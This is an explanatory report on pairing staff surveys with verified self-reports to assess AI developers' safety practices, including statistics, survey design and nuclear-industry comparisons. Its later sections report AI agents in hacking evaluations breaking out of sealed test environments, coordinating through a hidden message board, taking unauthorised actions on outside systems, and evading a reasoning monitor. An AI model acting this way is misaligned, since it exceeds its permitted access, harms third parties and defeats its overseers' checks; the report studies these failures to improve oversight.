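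Next, the organiser writes matched items, which are questions about the same practice for people who see different parts of it. For example, the Future of Life Institute asked companies in an earlier questionnaire which deadlines their whistleblowing policies set. The options included acknowledging a report within 7 days, giving an update within 30 and a final outcome within 90. To match this, the organiser would ask staff how long they waited for each reply the last time they reported a concern.

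All questions in the survey and the self-report should cover the same period, such as 1 January to 30 June 2027. Otherwise, a developer might report on its spring launch while its staff answer about the one before Christmas. Someone who left the company in March should answer only for January to March.

The survey takes place before anyone knows the verifier's findings. The developer could send its report to the organiser on 1 July, and staff and outsiders could answer over the next two weeks without seeing it. If staff read the report first, some will repeat it in their answers. If they read that a verifier found the company breaking its rule, some may wrongly remember having noticed this themselves.

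The verifiers work without seeing the survey answers. If they knew that staff had complained about one model, they would search its records harder than the others, and their finding would no longer be independent. Withholding the answers can make a breach take longer to find, because a tip from staff can be the quickest way to find one. The organiser can recover much of the benefit of such tips by showing the verifiers the answers after they have filed their first findings. It should also agree in advance to share an answer immediately if it suggests that people are in danger, and to record that it did so.

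Once both teams have filed their results, the organiser compares them under rules it set before collecting any data. It might call the survey unfavourable if at least 5% of the people who could have seen a breach say they saw one. Without such a rule, the organiser could call four complaints alarming at one company and negligible at another. It should also publish the response rate, since the people who didn't answer could hold any view.

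When survey results conflict with a verified report, the verifiers check the records again in light of the survey. They should re-examine every model from the period, not just the one staff mentioned, because a manager who sees a request for a single day's access log may be able to work out who complained. The organiser should publish both the original and the corrected findings so that readers can see how often the surveys and reports disagreed.

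### Matched items on testing before deployment

The Future of Life Institute asks companies whether external safety tests ended before or after "broad" internal deployment, which it defines as many teams having access for normal use. One developer might take "many" to mean three teams and another thirty, so matched items need a numerical threshold. In this example, wide access means that more than 100 employees have access, and a planned test is any safety test the developer listed in a written plan before testing began.

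| Subject | Question for the developer | Evidence for the verifier | Question for staff | Question for outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | For each new model, when did the last planned test end, and when did the 101st employee get access? | Test records and access logs | When did you first use each new model for ordinary work? (Testers: when did its planned tests end?) | When did you start and finish testing each model? |
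| Completeness | How many planned tests did you drop or cut short? | The test plan and the results | Did you see anyone drop or shorten a planned test to meet a deadline? | Did you get less time than the company had agreed? |
| Use of results | Who approved wide access, and which results did they have? | Approval records and the dates of the results | Did you see anyone approve wide access without the results? | When did you send the company your results? |
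| Version | Did you retrain any model between its last test and wide access? | Digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed files | Did you see anyone retrain a model in that period? | Not asked |
| Pressure | What happens when a planned test would delay a launch? | Cases in which tests ran late | When a launch date and a planned test conflict, which usually wins? | Did the company ever delay a launch so that you could finish? |

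No employee needs to know both dates to answer the timing questions, because the organiser can compare the date that early users give with the date that testers give, without using the verifier's records. But few people will remember the exact day, so the survey could show that staff used a model three weeks early, but not that they used it three hours early.

Every question for staff and outsiders also needs the answer "I could not have seen this".

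### Four patterns of agreement and disagreement

Each result has more than one possible explanation, even when the two tracks agree.

| Verified finding | Survey | Possible explanations | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Favourable | The developer follows the rule. Or it left a model off its list, and few staff knew about that model. | Rebuild the list of models from computing records |
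| Pass | Unfavourable | The verifier missed breaches that staff saw. Or staff are describing something that the rule allows. | Ask what staff saw, then search the records for every model |
| Fail | Favourable | The breach happened where few people could see it. Or staff saw it but were too loyal or frightened to report it. | Compare answers from people who could have seen it with everyone else's |
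| Fail | Unfavourable | The developer often breaks the rule. Or one notorious breach accounts for both results. | Count the separate breaches |

The results are hardest to interpret when a developer's report passes verification but its survey is unfavourable, because both may be accurate. Suppose a developer's records show that it finished testing all seven of its models before more than 100 employees got access, but a fifth of its engineers report using a model before its tests ended. The developer may have given 90 people early access each time. In that case the developer's claim and the engineers' reports are both true, and the problem is that the limit of 100 is too high.

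Staff may also be unhappy about problems that the records don't cover. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. Many could identify ethical risks in their systems but lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. The interviews were not specifically about frontier developers. But if engineers at a frontier developer were in the same position, they might rate its safety practice badly even if it completed every required test, because nobody acts on the results.

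When a check fails but the survey is favourable, the verifier may have made a mistake, such as misreading a time zone. Or a breach may have become so common that staff no longer see it as one. If every team has used new models early for two years, an employee may honestly answer that she has seen nothing unusual. Asking for dates instead of opinions reduces this problem.

### Meta's whistleblowing policy in 2026

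A real case at Meta resembles a passing report combined with an unfavourable survey. The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' own answers. In July 2026 Meta scored 4.7 overall, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. Meta got full marks for confidentiality and for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits. It was also the only one of the nine companies to score above zero for training staff and investigators.

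The evidence against Meta came from the press. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta claimed that she had violated a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and an emergency arbitration ruling prohibited her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing the agreement and by suppressing dissent in other cases.

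This was not a paired assessment, because nobody verified Meta's answers and a legal dispute with one former employee is no substitute for a survey of current staff. That employee, Wynn-Williams, left in 2017, long before Meta wrote its current AI safety framework.

The evidence in the index isn't enough to tell whether the reviewers are right that Meta's treatment of a public critic frightens the people who test its models. Those people might see a big difference between publishing a memoir and reporting a skipped test through an internal hotline, and might use the hotline without fear.

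Meta's overall score includes a 0 out of 10 on whether the company explicitly states that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. The institute gives a 0 when it finds no information, so Meta may have such an exception and not have disclosed it. Still, the policy and the legal case may not conflict on this point, since both suggest that a former employee would have reason to worry about speaking out.

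A survey paired with a verified report could show whether non-disparagement agreements at Meta discourage people from raising safety concerns. Meta would state how many people signed such agreements during the period and how many of the agreements had an exception for safety concerns. Verifiers would read a random sample of them. Current staff would say whether they could raise safety concerns without fear, and recent leavers would say whether they believed they could talk to a regulator. If nearly all the agreements contained the exception but half the leavers thought they had to stay silent, Meta would need to explain the agreements better. If the exception was missing, Meta would need to rewrite them.

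### How much a survey adds

The value of combining surveys with verified reports depends on how often each is wrong. Nobody has measured this at AI companies, so the figures in this example are invented. An observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer follows its testing rule. A developer that follows the rule has a 95% chance of passing verification and an 80% chance of a favourable survey. For a developer that doesn't, the chances are 30% and 40%.

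It is easier to see what follows from these figures by imagining 200 developers, half of which follow the rule:

| Result | Developers that follow the rule | Developers that don't | Share that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, favourable survey | 76 | 12 | 86% |
| Pass, unfavourable survey | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Fail, favourable survey | 4 | 28 | 13% |
| Fail, unfavourable survey | 1 | 42 | 2% |

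A verified pass alone would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 76%, because 95 of the 125 developers that pass follow the rule. Adding a favourable survey would raise the estimate from 76% to 86%, while adding an unfavourable one would lower it to 51%.

A pass and an unfavourable survey nearly cancel each other out. A pass is about 3.2 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.30) at a developer that follows the rule as at one that breaks it, and an unfavourable survey is 3 times as likely (0.60 ÷ 0.20) at a developer that breaks the rule as at one that follows it.

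This calculation multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if errors in the two tracks are independent. If staff are only repeating what they read in the verifier's finding, a favourable survey adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 76%. The same problem arises when several experts rely on one false document.

An organiser who suspects some copying between the tracks should discount agreement between them but take disagreement just as seriously as before. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the survey repeats the verifier's finding and a 50% chance that it is independent. A pass with a favourable survey then gives 80% instead of 86%. A pass with an unfavourable survey still gives 51%, because a survey that repeated a pass would have been favourable.

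The result also depends on the quality of the verification. If a lenient verifier passed 80% of the developers that break the rule, instead of 30%, a pass with a favourable survey would give only 70%. An organiser should therefore use different figures for a brief review of selected documents and an audit with access to decision records.

Following up a discrepancy can be more informative than either original result. Suppose a developer passes verification but its survey results are unfavourable, so the verifiers rebuild the list of models and check every access log. Suppose also that this check passes 95% of developers that follow the rule and 10% of those that break it. If its errors are independent of the earlier ones, another pass raises the estimated probability that the developer follows the rule from 51% to 91%, and a failure lowers it to 6%.

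### Whether the tracks measure the same practice

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a way to check whether different methods measure the same thing. It shows the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. At AI companies, the traits would be safety practices and the methods would be surveys and verified self-reports.

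The matrix below uses invented data for 100 teams and covers three practices: testing models before wide access, investigating staff concerns, and limiting who can use unreleased models.

| | Testing, verified | Concerns, verified | Access, verified | Testing, survey | Concerns, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns, verified | 0.25 | | | | |
| Access, verified | 0.30 | 0.20 | | | |
| Testing, survey | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.15 | | |
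| Concerns, survey | 0.15 | **0.45** | 0.10 | 0.65 | |
| Access, survey | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.15** | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The bold figures show how closely the survey and the verifiers agree about the same practice. Campbell and Fiske wanted these correlations to be clearly above zero and higher than those between different practices measured by different methods. Testing (0.50) and concerns (0.45) meet both conditions. Access doesn't, because staff's answers about access correlate more strongly with the verified findings about concerns (0.25) than with those about access (0.15). The organiser should probably not combine the two access results until it knows how staff understood the question.

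Campbell and Fiske also compared agreement between methods about one trait with the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The survey does badly on this comparison, because staff's answers about testing correlate more strongly with their answers about concerns (0.65) than with the verified findings about testing (0.50). Staff's general opinion of the company may be affecting all their answers, including those about testing.

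Combining surveys with verified reports works best when the two methods have little in common. If verifiers rely mainly on interviews with the people who filled in the survey, the results may agree because both depend on the same memories. The practices being measured also have to vary. If every team always finishes its tests, the survey answers and verified reports on that practice can't correlate, however accurate they are.

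A handful of companies is too few for such a matrix. With nine companies, an observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, so it could reflect strong agreement or none. With 100 unrelated teams, the interval would be about 0.34 to 0.63. But teams at the same company share managers and rules, so 100 teams from five companies would provide less information than 100 unrelated teams. Results for teams would also show which teams are more careful without showing which developers are.

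### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

Even a good matrix wouldn't show how often each track is wrong. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a method for estimating the error rates of two tests when nobody knows the right answers. They illustrated it with two tuberculosis skin tests given in a school district, where the disease was rare, and in a sanatorium, where it was common. They estimated that each test missed about 3% of cases.

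The Hui-Walter method works because the two groups provide enough numbers to solve for the unknowns. Two tests can produce four combinations of results. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: the true share of cases in each group, and two error rates for each test (how often it misses a real case and how often it raises a false alarm).

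An organiser could apply this to the testing rule by comparing models that a developer releases to the public with models that it uses only internally. Suppose developers follow the rule for 90% of public models and 50% of internal ones, and the two tracks have the error rates from the earlier example. The expected results for 1,000 models of each type are:

| Result | Public models | Internal models |
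|---|---|---|
| Pass, favourable survey | 696 | 440 |
| Pass, unfavourable survey | 189 | 185 |
| Fail, favourable survey | 64 | 160 |
| Fail, unfavourable survey | 51 | 215 |

The first figure comes from adding the models that get two favourable results correctly to those that get them by mistake:

> 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.696

Someone with only the table could recover the 90%, the 50% and all the error rates. A mirror-image solution, with "follows the rule" and "breaks the rule" swapped, fits the table equally well, so the organiser has to rule it out by assuming that both tracks do better than guessing.

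The method depends on three assumptions, all of which are hard to meet at AI companies. The two groups must differ in how often developers follow the rule, or the second group adds no useful information. Each track must also have the same error rates in both groups. That is doubtful because more staff see a public launch than an internal one, and verifiers may find better records for public launches.

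The third assumption is that the two tracks' errors are independent given the truth. If survey respondents always repeated the verifier's finding, the two tracks would never disagree, and the method would estimate that both were perfectly accurate. Partial copying would also make both tracks look more accurate than they are.

The small number of companies is a further problem. If an organiser divided nine companies into groups of five and four, a different result for one company in the larger group would raise one of that group's percentages by 20 points and lower another by the same amount. Counting models instead of companies would give more cases, such as 63 if each company had seven models, but these would not be independent because each company's models share the same testers, managers and staff.

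Researchers can add prior estimates of the error rates to the calculation, but with so few companies the result would mostly reflect those estimates. Planting false records and counting how many the verifiers find would measure one of the error rates more directly. The survey has no equally simple check, because an organiser can't stage a skipped safety test in front of staff without deceiving them.

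### One score or a profile of findings

An organiser could combine the results for every practice into a single score. An insurer could put that score straight into a pricing formula, and a company couldn't hide a bad score by advertising its best finding. But the score wouldn't show which practices are poor.

An organiser can use the probabilities from the earlier example to compare two developers on three practices. Developer X gets a pass and a favourable survey on each of two practices, but a fail and a favourable survey on the third. Its estimated chances of following the three rules are 86%, 86% and 13%, which average 62%. Developer Y gets a pass and a favourable survey on one practice, and a pass and an unfavourable survey on each of the other two. Its estimated chances are 86%, 51% and 51%, which average 63%.

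X and Y have almost identical averages, but X has probably broken a particular rule and should fix it, while nobody knows whether Y has broken any. If the practices were independent, X would have a 9% chance of following all three rules and Y a 23% chance, so a customer who needs all three would prefer Y.

Single scores also have arbitrary boundaries. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.28 points in July 2026, and graded that same score as a C in its report's table of results and a C+ in the text.

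A profile is a better main result than a single score. For each practice, it would give the verified finding, the survey result, the response rate, the evidence the verifiers saw and the outcome of any follow-up. Insurers and others who need one number could calculate it from the profile using their own weights. An organiser that publishes a score should put the worst verified finding next to it, so that readers can see a serious breach even if good results elsewhere raise the score.

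### How nuclear plants combine their evidence

No AI developer has published an assessment that combines surveys with verified reports, but nuclear plants have used several methods together for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2016 guide to safety culture self-assessments recommends questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and document review.

Each method can fill gaps left by the others. A questionnaire might show that maintenance workers are less willing than other staff to raise concerns, and interviews might reveal that a supervisor mocked the last person who did. An assessor who sits in on a planning meeting can see whether anyone questions the schedule. Documents show what the plant did about earlier concerns. The guide has assessors analyse the material from each method separately before they look for themes that appear across several methods. They compare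 the plant with the agency's description of a strong safety culture only after these steps.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the owner of a nuclear plant with serious performance problems to have outsiders assess the plant's safety culture. The commission's inspectors review that assessment and can do their own, using interviews, focus groups and observation. This is similar to verifying an AI developer's self-report, except that the regulator can keep a plant under closer inspection until it improves.

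Nuclear assessors don't usually keep their methods as separate as a paired assessment would. American plants often use survey results to decide what to ask in interviews. This is a sensible way to find and fix problems, but it makes the interviews a weaker independent check on the survey. A paired assessment gets some of both benefits by keeping the survey and the verified report separate at first, then sharing the survey results during the follow-up.

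The evidence that nuclear surveys are related to plant performance doesn't show how much the other methods add. Morrow and colleagues compared safety records only with questionnaire scores, so they could not say whether a plant with good scores but worrying interviews was more likely to have an accident.

AI assessors could also watch decisions being made, which neither surveys nor checks of old records allow. An evaluator with access to a company's offices could attend the meeting where managers decide whether a model is ready for wide use. She could see whether they had read the test results and how they responded if a tester asked for more time. Managers might behave better in her presence, so she should attend many ordinary meetings and compare what she sees with the records of meetings she missed.

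## What the combined evidence can and cannot show

A developer that passes verification and gets a favourable staff survey will want to tell its customers that it is safe. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The developer's report is true.
2. Staff follow the reported practices throughout the company.
3. The practices work.
4. The company will keep following them.
5. The practices in the assessment cover the main risks.

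Surveys and verified reports are much better evidence for some of these than for others.

| Premise | What verifiers contribute | What surveys contribute | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is true | Records that confirm or contradict each claim | People who saw something different | Tests of the verifiers' own accuracy |
| Staff follow the practices throughout | Random samples, and a list of models rebuilt from computing records | Answers from teams outside the sample | Automatic checks of every case |
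| The practices work | Proof that a test or safeguard existed and ran | Testers' opinions of its quality | Technical attacks on the safeguards, and investigations of incidents |
| The company will keep following them | Budgets, staffing and written commitments | Early news of pressure or departing colleagues | New checks after major changes |
| They cover the main risks | Little, because verifiers mostly check what the developer claims | Answers to an open question about what the assessment left out | Research on threats, and incidents at other companies |

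Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the report is true, and 90% sure of each of the four further premises if the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Perfect surveys and perfect verification could make the observer certain that the report is true and that staff follow the practices. The chance would then rise to 0.9³, or about 73%, because the other three premises depend mostly on other evidence. The 59% is a minimum for the chance that the developer is safe, not a best estimate, because a developer could be safe even if one of the premises is false, for instance if its models are too weak to do much damage.

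A narrower conclusion is easier to defend, such as "This developer finished its planned tests before wide internal access between January and June." This requires only that the report is true and that staff followed the practice throughout. With the same figures, the observer could be 81% sure of both.

### What two developers had reported by June 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index on 3 June 2026. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. Some of these incidents had begun before 3 June, so the companies' answers to the institute can be compared with what was already happening.

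OpenAI had meant the AI agents in its tests to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and agents first reached the internet on 26 May. In July they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems.

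Anthropic's incidents were smaller. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

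The Future of Life Institute did not ask whether test environments were sealed off from the internet, who watched them or who could stop an evaluation. OpenAI's answer about monitoring covered coding agents that help staff with their work, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. Even if the answer was completely true, readers could not have learned anything from it about the coming problem.

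When the institute asked about emergencies, OpenAI replied that its procedures included thresholds for escalating a problem and staff on call across the company. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A different team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed or understand how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI seems to have had the procedures it described, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

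Anthropic's answers to the Future of Life Institute had the same gap. Anthropic named the UK's AI Security Institute as an outside tester of hacking ability and linked to its published documents, but no question required the company to explain how it kept tests away from real systems. A direct question about break-ins might not have revealed them either. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that the earliest incident then known had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. If the Future of Life Institute had asked in May whether any model had broken into an outside system, Anthropic could sincerely have answered no.

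OpenAI led the Risk Assessment part of the index because of its broad evaluations and its work with many outside testers. Weeks later, the public learned that running an evaluation had caused OpenAI's worst known incident. The reviewers may still have been right about the quality of its testing, since they were asked to grade how thoroughly OpenAI tested its models, not whether the tests themselves were dangerous.

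### Whether staff or a verifier would have noticed

A survey at OpenAI could have revealed the problem, because at least one team had seen it. Suppose five people knew in late May that agents had reached the internet, and each was as likely to answer a survey as anyone else. A 48% response rate, as in the American nuclear survey, would give a 96% chance that at least one of them took part. A 15% response rate would give a 56% chance.

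Somebody would also have had to take their answers seriously. If those five were among 200 people who could have seen the problem, only 2.5% would report it, even if everyone took part and answered honestly. An organiser who counted a survey as unfavourable only when at least 5% reported a breach would have called this one favourable. A percentage threshold is sensible for reports of shortened tests, but one believable report of an agent escaping onto the internet should be enough to start an investigation.

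It is less clear that anyone could have reported Anthropic's incidents. Casar asked whether staff at Anthropic or at Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, but he writes that Anthropic did not address the question.

A verifier, by contrast, would have found Anthropic's fault the easier one to detect. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. Anyone who tried to load a web page from inside the environment would have discovered this in minutes. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence. It now asks its partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

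OpenAI had turned internet access off, and its agents got around the restriction through a flaw in other software. A verifier who only read the settings would probably have approved them. A verifier who also compared them with network records from the end of May would have had a much better chance of seeing the forbidden traffic. Neither would have checked the settings or the records if the assessment had covered only the timing of safety tests, as the matched questions on testing before wide access do.

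Random sampling would have been a poor way to find Anthropic's incidents. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its first full search covered about 141,000 test runs, six of which made up the three incidents it disclosed in July. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000 runs.

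Even the full search was incomplete. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff discovered these in August while gathering material for METR, and they included the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is encouraging evidence for outside checks, because just preparing for one led staff to an incident that the company's own search had missed.

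### What people could have known at the time

Some of the danger was clear before the break-ins, though these timelines don't show that everyone should have seen them coming. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had warned that a model with strong hacking skills could plausibly succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. By the end of May its staff had seen agents communicate and get online without permission. Anthropic had already described reckless behaviour by its models in earlier system cards, and it could have checked the internet connection at any time.

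Other things were much harder to foresee. Nobody had reason to expect Hugging Face in particular to be the target. Anthropic says its tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that showed mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. One of its models kept describing the internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company's earlier audits had not found any sign of such severe misbehaviour.

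OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but adds that it is writing with hindsight. Whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision on 27 June depends partly on what else they were dealing with. Their decision was understandable if they had seen 200 similar alerts that month and all had been harmless, but it is much harder to excuse if this was the only one. An investigator could test this by showing experienced security staff the evidence available that day, mixed with false alarms, and asking which evaluations they would have stopped.

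The outside investigation covered too short a period to answer that question. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the main attack but leaves out the team's discovery in May and the decision in June not to stop the evaluation. These two events reveal the most about safety practice, and although OpenAI's own report covers them, readers depend mainly on the company's account.

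Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

A company's first explanation can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after further experiments. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about themselves. A verifier who checked the July account only against the transcripts might have confirmed it, because the transcripts did contain those statements.

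### Keeping a weaker promise

A company can also improve its compliance by promising less. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

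A developer's safeguards might fall behind its newest model while a rival trails the developer by only a month. Carrying on would break the developer's promise under a rule like the old one, but a rule like the new one could allow it. The developer could then pass a compliance review with full marks, and its staff would truthfully report that they had seen no breach. At Anthropic, an employee who thought the company should have paused could still raise this as a safety concern. But she might have no violation to report, because the company updated its policy on reporting breaches to match the new framework.

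The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

The argument for such a condition is that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. In August, Anthropic distinguished between putting safety ahead of speed inside one company and slowing the whole field. It wrote that slowing the field requires coordination between governments and industry, to prevent a race to the bottom. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a pause if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

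A company that honestly makes a weaker promise may deserve more trust than one that makes a strong promise it plans to break. But when a company promises to stop if everyone else does, a verifier has nothing to check until there is an agreement.

The rewrite also had benefits. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which METR has reviewed and criticised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, partly because many of them need departments across the company to work together. Outsiders therefore gained more to check but lost an important promise, and they would not learn of either change from the word "compliant".

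Verifiers could address this by checking each developer against both its current framework and a fixed earlier version. They might report that a company "kept every promise in its 2026 framework but would have broken two in its 2025 framework". The company could then explain why it changed those two, and readers could decide whether they agreed. Climate questions could also help show whether priorities are changing even though the company is following all its rules. One possible sign is fewer staff each year saying that a safety test would take priority over a launch date.

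### When a good score is worth money

Companies have more reason to game an assessment once it affects their insurance premiums or sales. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the index is already affecting internal discussions at AI companies. That is partly good, since the institute wants companies to improve, but a company can also raise its score by moving people from practices that aren't measured to ones that are.

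One defence is to change some of the questions each time. Suppose an organiser publishes a list of 40 practices and checks ten of them. If the ten never change, a developer could neglect the other 30 without affecting its score. If the organiser instead draws ten at random after the assessment period ends, there is a 92% chance of checking at least one neglected practice when a developer has neglected eight of the 40. Random selection is less effective at catching a single neglected practice, which has only a 25% chance of being checked.

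Changing the questions makes it harder to compare one year with the next. An organiser could keep five questions permanently and rotate the other five. Comparing results on the two sets would also help to reveal gaming. If developers pass 95% of the checks on the permanent questions and 60% of those on the rotating ones, they may be concentrating on what they know is coming. The rotating questions might also be harder, so the organiser should see whether the gap grows as developers get used to the permanent ones.

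Rewards also give companies a stronger reason not to look for incidents, since counting incidents penalizes the developers that look hardest. It would be fairer to publish how much each company searched, such as Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, next to what it found, and to give credit for the search. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Auditors can do this even if the full list of practices is public, as long as developers can't predict which ones will be checked.

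### How long a finding stays true

On 8 July, OpenAI rebuilt the system its agents had misused, and the agents got back onto the internet the same day. If a verifier had confirmed the repair that morning, the finding could have been out of date by evening.

Most findings will last longer than that, but not necessarily until the next annual review. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that a change in models, staff or systems makes a correct finding false. The chance that the finding is still true is 81% after four weeks and 26% after six months.

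The company's overall judgement can change too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "very low" in February and "low" in August. A customer still relying on the February rating in the autumn would have thought the risk was lower than Anthropic did.

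Reviewing everything more often would be expensive and leave staff little time for other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor settings that can change overnight. For a sealed test environment, this could mean automatically trying to reach the internet from inside it before every evaluation, and reviewing it again whenever a much more capable model is placed in it.

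The conditions on a finding can be brief. A reader who saw "This environment was sealed when we tested it with Model A on 3 March" would know not to rely on the finding for Model B.

### Faults that nobody knows about

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and that the discovery made it revise a past risk rating, which had been wrong from the beginning.

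The surveys and verified reports could easily have agreed that the filter covered all chats. Staff who believed it did would have said so, and a verifier who tested it only on the public product would have seen it working. Their agreement would have looked like strong evidence, even though both sources would have missed the same gap in coverage outside the public product.

In the earlier example of 200 developers, 88 had both a pass and a favourable survey, and 76 of those 88 (86%) followed the rule. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 rule-breakers have a fault that nobody inside has noticed. These 20 look just like developers that follow the rule, so about 15 of them get both good results, as do about ten of the other 80 rule-breakers. The share of developers with both good results that follow the rule then falls to about 75%. Even if the verifiers and staff made no mistakes about anything people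 knew, that share could rise only to 83%, because all 20 developers with hidden faults would get both good results.

Asking more people would not solve this problem. A technical test might, since it doesn't depend on anyone already suspecting a fault. For example, an engineer could write a harmless message that should set off the filter, and regularly send it through every route by which people use the models. If the message got through on one route, she would know the filter was off there. She would need a complete list of routes, which a verifier could compile from network records instead of the filter team's documents.

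Automatic checks can also miss problems. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the most worrying incident. The model had reasoned that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Software that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

Other companies' accidents are probably the best source of questions that nobody has thought to ask. Anthropic started looking for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and then encouraged other developers to do the same. An organiser could make this a standing question: "When another developer disclosed a serious failure, did you check whether you had the same fault, and what did you find?" Verifiers could examine the search. A developer that asked itself this in late July would have had good reason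 to test its internet restrictions, even if its staff had never seen anything wrong.

### Comparing developers across countries

Developers in different countries disclose different things, partly because their legal requirements differ. Explaining Chinese regulation to reviewers doesn't remove this difference. The Future of Life Institute itself says that the ratings of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. A company's grade can therefore depend partly on the country it is in.

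Public evidence can make a company's safety practice look weaker or stronger than it is. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to draft Chinese national standards on labelling AI content and on the security of AI services. Such work, like private reports to a regulator, may give outsiders little evidence of what happens inside the company. A company may also publish a detailed framework mainly because local law requires one, and then do no more for safety than a competitor that discloses little.

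Surveys have a similar problem. Suppose ten employees at each of two developers have seen the same kind of breach. At the first developer, six are willing to tell a researcher because their country's law protects people who report breaches. Only two are willing at the second, which is in a country without that protection. The first developer would then appear to have three times as many witnesses.

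Researchers could reduce this bias by asking staff whether a colleague could safely report a breach, and by comparing each company with its own earlier results before comparing it with foreign rivals. Technical tests work better across countries than surveys do, as METR's evaluations of downloadable Chinese models show, but they can't measure a company's internal practices.

If a company publishes nothing about a practice and its staff cannot safely answer questions about it, researchers should mark the practice as unknown, as they would an unanswered survey question.
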